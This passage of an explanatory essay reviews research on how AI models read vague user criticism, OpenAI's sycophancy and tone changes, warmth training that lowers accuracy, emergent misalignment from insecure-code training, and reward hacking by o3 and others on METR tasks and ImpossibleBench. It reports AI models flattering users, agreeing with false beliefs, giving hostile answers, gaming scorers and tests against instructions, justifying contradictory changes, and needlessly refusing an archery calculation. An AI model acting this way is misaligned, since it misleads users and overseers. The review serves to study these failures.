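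However, people's guesses varied more than the models' did, so a model could be right about what students usually mean by a word but too sure that a particular student means the same. The researchers also picked the less subjective pairs of opposites from the game, which probably made agreement easier.

### Judging conduct or expressing a feeling

A student who tells an assistant "That was mean" is judging what it did, and may also be expressing hurt. A student who says "I feel awful" is expressing a feeling without accusing anyone. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, tested whether people and models can tell such remarks apart. They used transcripts of TED talks and a theory from linguistics that sorts evaluative language into three classes. Affect covers feelings, such as "scared". Judgement covers people's character and behaviour,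 such as "kind", "unfair" or "mean". Appreciation covers the qualities of things, such as "boring".

Twenty-four linguistics students labelled the sentences of 22 talks, with two students to each talk. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and her labels served as the answer key for three models. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

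| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

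The students agreed least about Judgement. In one talk, the speaker complained about people who "just didn't really like the music". One student labelled this a feeling because it mentions disliking something. The other labelled it a judgement of those people, and the researchers thought this second label was right.

The models agreed with the researcher more often than the students did in all three classes, but they often mistook judgements for expressions of feeling. They found 84 to 90% of the sentences she had labelled Affect but only 16 to 22% of those she had labelled Judgement. An essay assistant that made this mistake with "That was mean" would interpret the comment as a sign that the student was upset and offer comfort, but it would have no reason to reconsider its wording or the C.

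Extra training didn't remove the difficulty. Qwen got better at spotting evaluative sentences, but its labelling of all three classes got worse. However, the researchers had also changed the task so that a sentence could belong to several classes at once.

These results are weak evidence about the best models or the best human readers. None of the annotators was a native English speaker, the students didn't discuss their disagreements about particular sentences before the researchers compared them, and a single person supplied the answer key. With agreement this low, some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible readings. The results still count against the idea that people share one clear reading of evaluative language that models merely have to match.

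### Dissatisfaction that never becomes a complaint

Unlike the student, many users don't say when an answer dissatisfies them, as Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Fluent Responses* when they tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages. Their data came from 107 English conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer.

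Each system ranked the messages by how likely the writer was to be dissatisfied. The score is roughly the share of top-ranked messages whose writers were dissatisfied, averaged over different cutoffs. A random ranking scores 17.8% and a perfect one 100%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The best methods scored about 33%, including a very small language model trained on a few hundred of the messages. Showing GPT-5.1 the answer the user was reacting to lowered its score to about 20%, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for annoyance.

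The examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and asked for "5 more", yet was dissatisfied. A Japanese user told ChatGPT it had the wrong television programme but hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying.

Some information came from how a message differed from the user's previous one. For example, a student who normally writes full sentences may mean something by suddenly answering "fine". One method that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0% on the latest message alone and 32.8% when it also had the previous one. The previous message brought no such benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but those samples were very small.

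Saito and colleagues compared systems with one another, not with human readers, so the low scores don't show that people would do better. They also don't show that models misread complaints, because many of the dissatisfied messages contain no complaint. The scores do suggest that a developer who collects remarks like "That was mean" hears from only some of the students who minded. Those who stayed silent may have minded something else.

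### Two studies of what feedback adds

Even a correct reading of a vague criticism is useful only if it improves the next answer. Two groups of researchers tested whether it does in real conversations, and their results seem to contradict each other.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted a user's message as feedback if it praised an answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, nearly every user message from the fifth onwards contained feedback by this broad definition, and most of it was negative.

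They then took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write two new answers to each, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the user's feedback. When a reward model scored both answers against the original request, it rated the one that used the feedback higher in only 19% of cases. This is unsurprising, because an answer fitted to a wish the user hadn't yet mentioned can look odd beside the first request. But the share was still only 48% when the reward model was also given the feedback.

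The researchers also trained two older models of about 7 billion parameters on the new answers. They scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests. The two tests use different scales:

| Model and source of the conversations | Short questions, trained without feedback | Short questions, trained with feedback | Hard questions, trained without feedback | Hard questions, trained with feedback |
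|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped on short questions in three of four cases and hurt on hard questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard questions already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to look for unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Similarly, an essay assistant trained on many complaints about bluntness could be too gentle with a student who had explicitly asked for frankness.

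Praise was no safer as a guide. Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than requests picked at random. The researchers read some of them and found users praising models for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage a model to go further with a harmful task. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward compliance with these requests.

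Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its effect hides the benefit. They wanted cases in which they knew exactly what was wrong. So they took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant one fault in each. There were four kinds of fault:

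- swapping a cause and its effect;
- leaving out a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts;
- replacing a name, number or software library with a wrong one;
- reversing a piece of logic, such as turning "true" into "false".

That made 2,000 faulty answers. The model also wrote three short replies to each, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. One said only that the answer was wrong, one said what was wrong, and one said how to fix it. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3 8B, then revised the answers with or without one of these replies.

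| What the model received | Faults fixed, large model | Faults fixed, small model | Reduction in unfixed faults, large model | Reduction in unfixed faults, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% | 25% | 20% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% | 47% | 33% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% | 68% | 62% |

The last two columns show what share of the faults that remained without feedback disappeared with it. A bare "wrong" removed a fifth to a quarter of them for both models, and the full correction removed about two-thirds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the small model gained more, which is true in percentage points, but this is mainly because it had more faults to fix.

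The researchers tried the two vaguer kinds of reply on only 400 faulty answers, so the large model's gain of about three points from "wrong" could be partly chance. The small model's ten-point gain is too large to be chance. For swapped causes and effects, the bare reply even seemed to hurt the large model, whose success fell from 84.8% to 79.6%. The researchers' text gives somewhat lower figures for the small model than their tables do, but the benefit from a full correction is equally clear in both.

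### Where "That was mean" falls on this scale

The student's remark is more specific than "something is wrong" but less specific than "this is what is wrong", because it names a kind of fault without identifying which part of the comment had it. "That was bad" would be among the vaguest replies. "The wording was harsh" identifies what was wrong, and "Start with what works" gives a way to fix it.

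If faults of manner behaved like the planted faults, the small model would fix between 59.5% and 65.9% of them when told "That was mean", and 80.8% if the student explained what to do. The regression in the first position also learned more from specific complaints.

There are good reasons to doubt that the figures carry over to comments on essays. The planted faults were in facts, logic and code, where an answer is usually right or wrong. The researchers also tried planting faults in creative writing, but when they checked a sample by hand, only 59.4% of the altered texts were worse, compared with 92.2% for the technical requests. They left creative writing out of their main results. An essay is probably closer to the creative texts, because people can disagree about whether a change made it worse.

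Every answer in the experiment contained a fault, so a reply of "wrong" was always justified, and a model that gave way to every complaint would have done well. The experiment therefore measures what a model gains from justified criticism, but does not measure how much damage it would do by obeying unjustified criticism.

The same researchers also used feedback from real conversations, but first had a model remove whatever didn't apply to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it vegan, the complaint tells a developer little about what other users want. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback. Its instructions included "I don't like your tone" as an example of feedback to discard, so it would probably have discarded "That was mean" too.

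That filter makes sense for improving answers about software. But for manners, developers want to know which complaints about tone are personal and which point to a fault most people would recognise, and the filter assumes the answer. A polite sneer might offend nearly every student, and a rule that treats all complaints about tone as matters of taste would hide this.

On the feedback that remained, the large model's success rose from 70% to 89% and the small one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults). A revision written in response to a complaint is also more likely to address that complaint, whether or not the answer improves.

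### Corrections that judge models miss

The two studies conflict less when we consider how the results were measured. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare revisions written with and without feedback. When the large model wrote the revisions, Gemini judged the version without feedback better in 37.8% of comparisons and the version with feedback better in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. But the revisions written without feedback had fixed fewer faults.

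Such a preference isn't always wrong. When both revisions fix the fault, the one written without feedback may be better in other ways. So the researchers looked only at cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not:

| Who wrote the revisions | Kind of fault | Number of cases | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | Planted | 205 | 54.6% |
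| Small model | Planted | 574 | 80.8% |
| Large model | Real feedback | 215 | 34.0% |
| Small model | Real feedback | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge could detect the planted faults. When it compared an original answer with the faulty copy, which differed in little else, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It also reliably recognised successful corrections when the researchers showed it the fault, but it missed them when it had to find the fault itself in two long answers that differed in many ways.

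Part of the explanation seems to be polish. Without feedback, models focused more on tone, layout and length, while feedback directed them towards the content. In a further test, the large model revised its answer twice. In 123 cases, only the version that used feedback in the second round fixed the fault, but the judge preferred that version in 34.2% of those cases.

Shared weaknesses are another part, because a model that can't find a fault alone is worse at noticing that someone else has removed it. When the large model judged the small model's answers, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the fault unaided, and in 72.2% of those where it had needed the feedback.

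The paper's title overstates these results, because the judges detected many corrections. In a smaller trial with a third model, GPT-OSS 20B, the judge preferred the corrected answer 95.2% of the time. The researchers also speculate that feedback carries information that the models lack entirely. That may be true of some real complaints, but a judge that detects a fault in one comparison and misses it in another already contains the relevant information.

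The essay assistant risks making a comment sound warmer without fixing its real fault. Suppose a student calls a comment mean because it wrongly accuses her of copying. One revision drops the accusation but stays terse, while another adds some praise and keeps the accusation. A judge model that isn't given her complaint could easily rate the second higher.

This partly explains the results of Liu and colleagues, whose reward model also failed to prefer answers that used the feedback. It explains their training results less well, because one of their models scored 31.8 on hard questions with feedback and 51.7 without, and a judge's bias towards polished answers would have to be very strong to produce that gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They also discarded about half of the real feedback, much of it personal, while Liu and colleagues kept it all.

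Both studies most plausibly show that a justified criticism helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Whether training on thousands of such criticisms makes a model better at answering other people depends on which ones a developer keeps and how the training uses them.

### A test for words like "mean"

An experiment on manners could adapt the method of planting faults. Researchers would take essay comments that both students and teachers found acceptable and plant a single fault in some of them, such as a sneer, harsher wording, missing praise or an undeserved low mark. They would leave the others unchanged, including some that give a deserved C. Each student would then read a comment on their own essay and react in their own words. Students who complained would also write down privately what they wanted changed, before they saw any revision.

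To test how well models read the complaint, models and experienced tutors would see it with the essay and the comment, then choose which of the six possible meanings the student intended. Random guesses would be right about one time in six. If models matched the students' private answers as often as tutors did, they would be reading the word as people do. If tutors and models were both right only 50% of the time, the word itself would be too ambiguous, as the fourth position holds, and a better model wouldn't help unless it asked the student what they meant.

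To test what the word "mean" adds, models would revise each faulty comment under five conditions: with no complaint, after "That was bad", after "That was mean", after a description of the fault, and after an instruction to fix it. Comparing the revisions after "bad" and "mean" would measure how much it helps to name the unkindness. If there were no difference, models would be using "mean" only as a sign that something was wrong.

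A revision should count as a success only if it removes the fault and leaves the rest alone. The comments without a planted fault would show how often a model softens a fair verdict just because someone objected to it. Students and teachers should judge the revisions without knowing which condition each came from. The researchers should report the two groups' judgments separately, since students and teachers may disagree about what is mean.

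The experiment would have to be fairly large. If every condition used different comments, researchers would need about 350 comments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of faults fixed. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 per condition.

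## What happens when a criticism becomes a training target

Training a model on complaints also changes its answers to people who never complained, including some who liked the old answers. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's tone since early 2025. Within about a year, users called the chatbot sycophantic, cold, overfamiliar and preachy, and OpenAI changed it repeatedly in response.

### Clicks as a reward

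On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and the reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the click reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each reward signal had.

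Nobody has to alter the primary signal to weaken it. Suppose the reward for an essay comment is:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × click score

An honest comment gets a main score of 0.8 and a click score of 0.3, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. With no weight on clicks, the honest comment leads by 0.3. The lead shrinks as the click weight w grows and disappears when w reaches one third. At w = 0.4 training favours the flattering comment, although the honest comment's main score is still 0.3 higher.

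Testing the changes separately could mislead, as similar arithmetic shows. If the honest comment starts with a lead of 0.30 and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12, it stays ahead by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. All three together put the flattering comment ahead by 0.06.

OpenAI also tested the combined update. Results from its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the group seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update's training had also used as a reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on such a test, however it gets them. This is an inference, since OpenAI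 says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' remark was even vaguer than "That was mean", but it pointed to a fault that the scores had missed.

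OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A student may give a flattering comment on an essay a thumbs-up on Monday and resent the comment on Friday, when the teacher gives the essay a C, but the thumbs-up records only the first reaction. OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and change the model's training and instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

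### From "cold" to "overfamiliar"

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described its default style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". SQ Magazine reported that users complained it felt cold and too formal. On 15 August, OpenAI announced a warmer version.

OpenAI took the complaint that GPT-5 was cold to mean that it was "too reserved and professional", so the company added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. That was a reasonable interpretation, but OpenAI had also taken GPT-4o away and then, on 12 August, given it back to all paying users. Some people who called GPT-5 cold may have missed the model they were used to, and small acknowledgements wouldn't have helped them.

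OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. A test based on that narrow definition could miss a sincere-sounding comment that raises a deserved C to a B without flattering anyone.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported in its headline that a backlash had already begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases*.

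In October, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 Instant, the version for quick answers, to recognise possible signs of distress and respond in supportive, grounding language, with guidance from mental health experts. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a successor that was "warmer by default". In one sample answer, the model comforts somebody who has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting, and ends with "Take a breath. You're good."

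Users soon complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) later acknowledged. GPT-5.2 kept the warmer tone in December. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the same model "more measured and grounded". The January change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation, so not every step in this history involved training. OpenAI hasn't explained what it did for several of the steps.

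### What OpenAI took "preachy" and "cringe" to mean

By early 2026, users were complaining about the comforting language instead. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some had cancelled their subscriptions. On 3 March OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and posted that it "reduces the cringe".

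OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), prints old and new answers side by side, which gives outsiders an unusually clear view of how the company interpreted its critics. OpenAI took "preachy" to mean unnecessary refusals, excessive caution and moralising introductions. In its example, a user wants help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant first declined to calculate how to hit a real target at long range, then offered general physics. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for details of the bow, the arrow and the distance, and offered to work out the launch angle.

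OpenAI presents this as the removal of a long preamble, but the new model also complies with a request the old one refused. Complying was the right fix if users minded the refusal, but if they minded only the preamble, a one-sentence refusal would have been enough. A complaint about a model's tone can thus change which requests it refuses. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* notes some safety trade-offs in OpenAI's own report on the model, though nothing ties them to the change in tone.

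OpenAI took "cringe" to mean that the model was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions and emotions, which closely matches the Reddit complaints. The example it chose is less convincing. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". The new answer drops that sentence, but its first paragraph still says that the trouble usually isn't that something is wrong with the person, and near the end it adds that this is "Not a personal failure." At least in this answer, the model still makes the assumption behind the phrase that users mocked.

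OpenAI also promised fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Less than four months earlier, the sample answer about the spilled coffee had ended with nearly the same words. The person with the coffee had asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot, whereas many of the people complaining in 2026 weren't upset. So a rule that rewards or penalises the phrase regardless of context will be wrong for some users.

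On 16 March, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "If you want…", which appear in several of the GPT-5.3 answers it had published as improvements 13 days before. In May, it cut unnecessary follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis with GPT-5.5 Instant, and later that month it cut overlong answers full of bullet points. In June, it said the model should adapt better when users clarify what they mean or push back, instead of repeating its original approach. This helps when the user is right, but the model also needs to recognize when the user is wrong, such as when a student disputes a C they deserved.

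It is tempting to read this history as a pendulum in which each correction caused the next complaint. The evidence for that is uneven:

| Change | Later complaint | What links them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks added to the reward, April 2025 | "Sycophantic" | OpenAI says the clicks probably contributed |
| Steps against sycophancy, from late April 2025 | GPT-5 is "cold" | Only the order of events, and GPT-5 was a new model in many other ways |
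| Warmer default in GPT-5.1, November 2025 | "Overfamiliar" | OpenAI places the complaints after the launch but doesn't name warmth as the cause |
| Training on distress and the warmer default, late 2025 | "Preachy", "cringe" | OpenAI accepts the complaints; the similar wording suggests a link |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Teaser-style endings | Probably none, because GPT-5.2's answers had them too |

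### A reward that spread

OpenAI did trace one habit to its source. The complaints about overfamiliarity had prompted it to check GPT-5.1's verbal tics, and it found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The use of both words kept growing with later models, and OpenAI eventually looked for the cause.

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the other answers averaged. Its instructions included a request for playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers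 with those words.

The developers applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward made a playful tic more frequent, some answers containing the tic became examples for later training, and the model then produced it more readily everywhere. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had.

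Condescension is harder to count than mentions of goblins. If a developer rewards comforting language in conversations with distressed people, the same process could spread that language to answers for people who are only asking a question. "Take a breath" may have spread this way, but OpenAI hasn't published an investigation of that phrase comparable to the one on goblins.

### Warmer models and their mistakes

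ChatGPT's updates changed many things at once, so they can't show what warmth does by itself. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, came closer to isolating its effect. They trained warmer versions of five models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then asked the original and warmer versions the same questions.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) first described this work. The training examples were existing answers rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy with the user's particular situation, sincere reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, an inclusive "we", and the tone of a conversation with a trusted friend. They also required each rewritten answer to keep every factual detail unchanged and stay about the same length. If the rewriting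 followed these instructions, it added no errors for the models to learn from.

Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* reports that the warmer models still made 10 to 30% more mistakes and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The researchers evaluated more than 400,000 responses to questions about medical advice, false information and conspiracy theories.

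Those percentages need careful reading, because Rocher and colleagues describe the models as "up to 30% less accurate", which is different from making 30% more mistakes. If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, 30% more mistakes means 26 wrong answers, while a 30% drop in accuracy means 44. These summaries show the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size.

Any further training on style might damage a model, so the researchers also trained models in the same way to sound colder. These models did not show the same loss of accuracy, which makes warmth a better explanation for the loss than retraining itself.

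The experiment doesn't show that every kind of warmth makes models less reliable. "Validate their feelings" is close to "agree with them", and a model could easily learn to agree from examples of validation. OpenAI's "Good question" is a much milder form of warmth. In the study's 2025 title, warmth training "makes" models less reliable, which was softened to "can" reduce accuracy when Nature published the study in April 2026.

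The result is still relevant to the essay. Suppose a developer correctly reads "That was mean" as a complaint about wording, and trains the assistant on gentler comments with the same verdicts. The assistant may still become more willing to accept a student's mistaken claim that the essay deserved a B.

One possible fix, as with blunt wording and missing praise in the regression, is to show the model one trait without the other. A developer could add many examples in which a warm answer firmly contradicts the user. It is not yet known whether this would remove the effect or only reduce it, but the same experimental design could test that.

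### Insecure code and ill will

Training a model to have one trait can also change other, seemingly unrelated traits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no mention of violence or power. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

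In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the hostility. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so its flaws can't explain the different results. The two cases differed in whether supplying the code wronged the user.

This suggests that the model had connected secretly harming a user with ill will in general, and that training strengthened the general trait because that was an easy way to fit the examples. The result gives some support to the view that language models have learned what evaluative words mean, since a model with no general notion of malice would have been unlikely to go from bad code to threats. But it also means that a developer who trains on one trait can't assume the others will stay the same.

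The persona vectors described earlier offer a simple picture of how this could happen. If a model represents warmth and agreement as directions in its activations that are 60 degrees apart, moving the activations two units towards warmth also moves them one unit towards agreement. A developer could change one trait without the other only if the two directions were at right angles.

The picture is probably too simple. If it were right, a colder model would also agree less and so make fewer mistakes than the original on questions where users are wrong. The Oxford control tested whether retraining did damage, and finding no damage is a weaker result than finding an improvement. Betley and colleagues' model was also inconsistent, since it answered most of the selected questions without hostility. Still, both experiments suggest that a model doesn't store "warm" or "malicious" as a separate setting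 that training can change without affecting anything else.

### Misreading, crude measures and incompatible wishes

Complaints about ChatGPT kept changing direction, and at least three explanations are possible. OpenAI may have misread the complaints. It may have read them correctly but trained or tested the model on a crude measure of what it had understood. Or its users may have wanted things that no single default behavior could provide.

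A crude measure is the best-supported explanation for the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI already had a written policy against sycophancy, so it knew that people shouldn't get flattery in place of help, but users' clicks measured something else. People do prefer flattering answers in some settings. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants in a study published in *Science* preferred sycophantic models to more candid ones, even when the sycophantic models gave them bad advice. The flattery also made participants less willing to apologise and surer that they were right. A developer could therefore measure people's immediate preferences perfectly and still train the model to serve them badly. Misreading also played some part, because OpenAI took the A/B results as evidence that the update was good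 for users.

There is too little evidence about "cold" to choose among the three explanations. For "cringe", OpenAI's stated diagnosis was close to what users had said, which counts against a simple misreading. The San Francisco answer fits a crude measure better, because the new model avoids the offending sentence but still reassures someone who hadn't asked for reassurance. "Preachy" may have been partly misread, if some people who used the word objected to the lecture and not to the refusal.

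Incompatible wishes would explain why opposite complaints came so close together. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that with 500 million weekly users, one default "can't capture every preference". It has since added controls that make ChatGPT more or less warm and more or less enthusiastic. People who want different things aren't always impossible to satisfy together, though. Suppose 30% of users want warmth at level 2 on a ten-point scale, 40% want level 5 and 30% want level 8:

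| Default warmth | Complaints if people tolerate a gap of 3 | Complaints if people tolerate a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30%, all "cold" | 70%, all "cold" |
| 5 | None | 60%, half "cold" and half "condescending" |
| 8 | 30%, all "condescending" | 70%, all "condescending" |

With the greater tolerance, a developer who moves from 2 to 8 hears opposite complaints from different people, although a default of 5 would have pleased everybody. With the smaller tolerance, no default pleases everybody, and the developer has to let people choose. No user has changed their mind in either case, so contradictory complaints don't show that users are fickle.

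A warmth setting is only a partial solution. OpenAI notes that preferences vary from one conversation to the next as well as from person to person. If a warmer model also agrees more with the user, a student who turns up the warmth may get less accurate comments without asking for them.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations using data that outsiders don't have. To check for misreading, it could ask people who complain about an answer what they would change, then show them versions that differ in only one respect. Someone who calls the archery answer preachy could compare a short refusal, a lecture followed by help, and help with no lecture. If most people who made that complaint were content with the short refusal, OpenAI would have misread "preachy."

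When a measure is crude, the score keeps rising as training continues, while the judgements of people who know what it was meant to capture level off or fall. For the April update, OpenAI could train eight models, covering every combination of with or without clicks, memory and fresher data, and test each for sycophancy. This would show whether the clicks were enough on their own to cause the damage or whether it came from the combination. Asking the same users about the same answers a few weeks later would also help, because the company's explanation depends on a difference between short-term and long-term satisfaction.

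OpenAI would need repeated ratings from the same people to tell whether incompatible wishes vary by person or by conversation. It could randomly assign each person warmer and plainer answers over several weeks, in different kinds of conversation. If each person's ratings were stable but differed from other people's, a personal setting would be the right remedy. If the same person wanted warmth in one conversation and plainness in another, the model would have to infer from each conversation which the person wanted. The experiment should also score the answers for accuracy, because ratings alone would not reveal errors in answers whose tone people liked.

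## Whether a system that knows what was meant acts on it

Bensinger claims that a system can know what people want and not act on it. Programming tasks are a better first test of this claim than an essay assistant, because people disagree about which comments on an essay are honest enough. In a programming task, a program scores the result, and testers can read the model's work to see how it got the score.

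### What o3 did and what it said afterwards

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, gives models tasks in software development and AI research. It first tries the tasks on people and models to make sure the instructions are clear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several models still earned high scores by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

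An early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, did this in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, including all 21 runs of one task. On a larger set, HCAST, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs. One likely reason is that on RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring program. METR thinks its count may have missed a significant number of cases.

After o3 produced a plan to game the scorer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its gaming was what the user wanted.

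METR also tried making the intention explicit beforehand. It added a sentence or two to the task that o3 had gamed in every run, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to game it:

| Added instruction | Plans to game, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

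With 20 runs each, the differences between these counts could be due to chance. But if an instruction had cut the true rate to 50%, METR would have had only about a 6% chance of counting 14 or more. So the instructions probably didn't help much, at least on the task that o3 was most prone to game.

People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task the way the models did. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat and occasionally used them.

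### When the tests contradict the instructions

In METR's tasks, someone has to judge whether an unusual solution counts as cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of the need for that judgement. They altered the tests in existing programming problems so that no program could both pass them and follow the written instructions. They told the models that the instructions took priority over the tests, so a model that passes has violated the instructions, and the ideal score is zero.

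The problems came in two sizes: 349 tasks in large software projects and 103 short, self-contained ones. The table shows how often three models passed when the altered tests contradicted the original ones:

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Large projects, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Large projects, with a way to stop and ask for a human | 9% | 12% | A much smaller drop |
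| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | Over 85% | – |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |

In another version, where the researchers changed one expected result instead of adding a contradictory one, GPT-5 passed 76% of the large tasks.

The strict instructions already told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. But in the standard set-up, a model that did so got a message that its work had failed, and had to carry on. When Zhong and colleagues added a command that ended the session, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell by 45 percentage points. Much of its gaming seems to have depended on having no accepted way to stop and report a wrong test. An essay assistant would face similar pressure if a student responded to every honest comment by asking it to try again until they were satisfied.

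Some passes may also have been mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 once made a change that contradicted its instructions, then defended the change by claiming that it kept older software working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding of the task.

### A model too prone to gaming to measure

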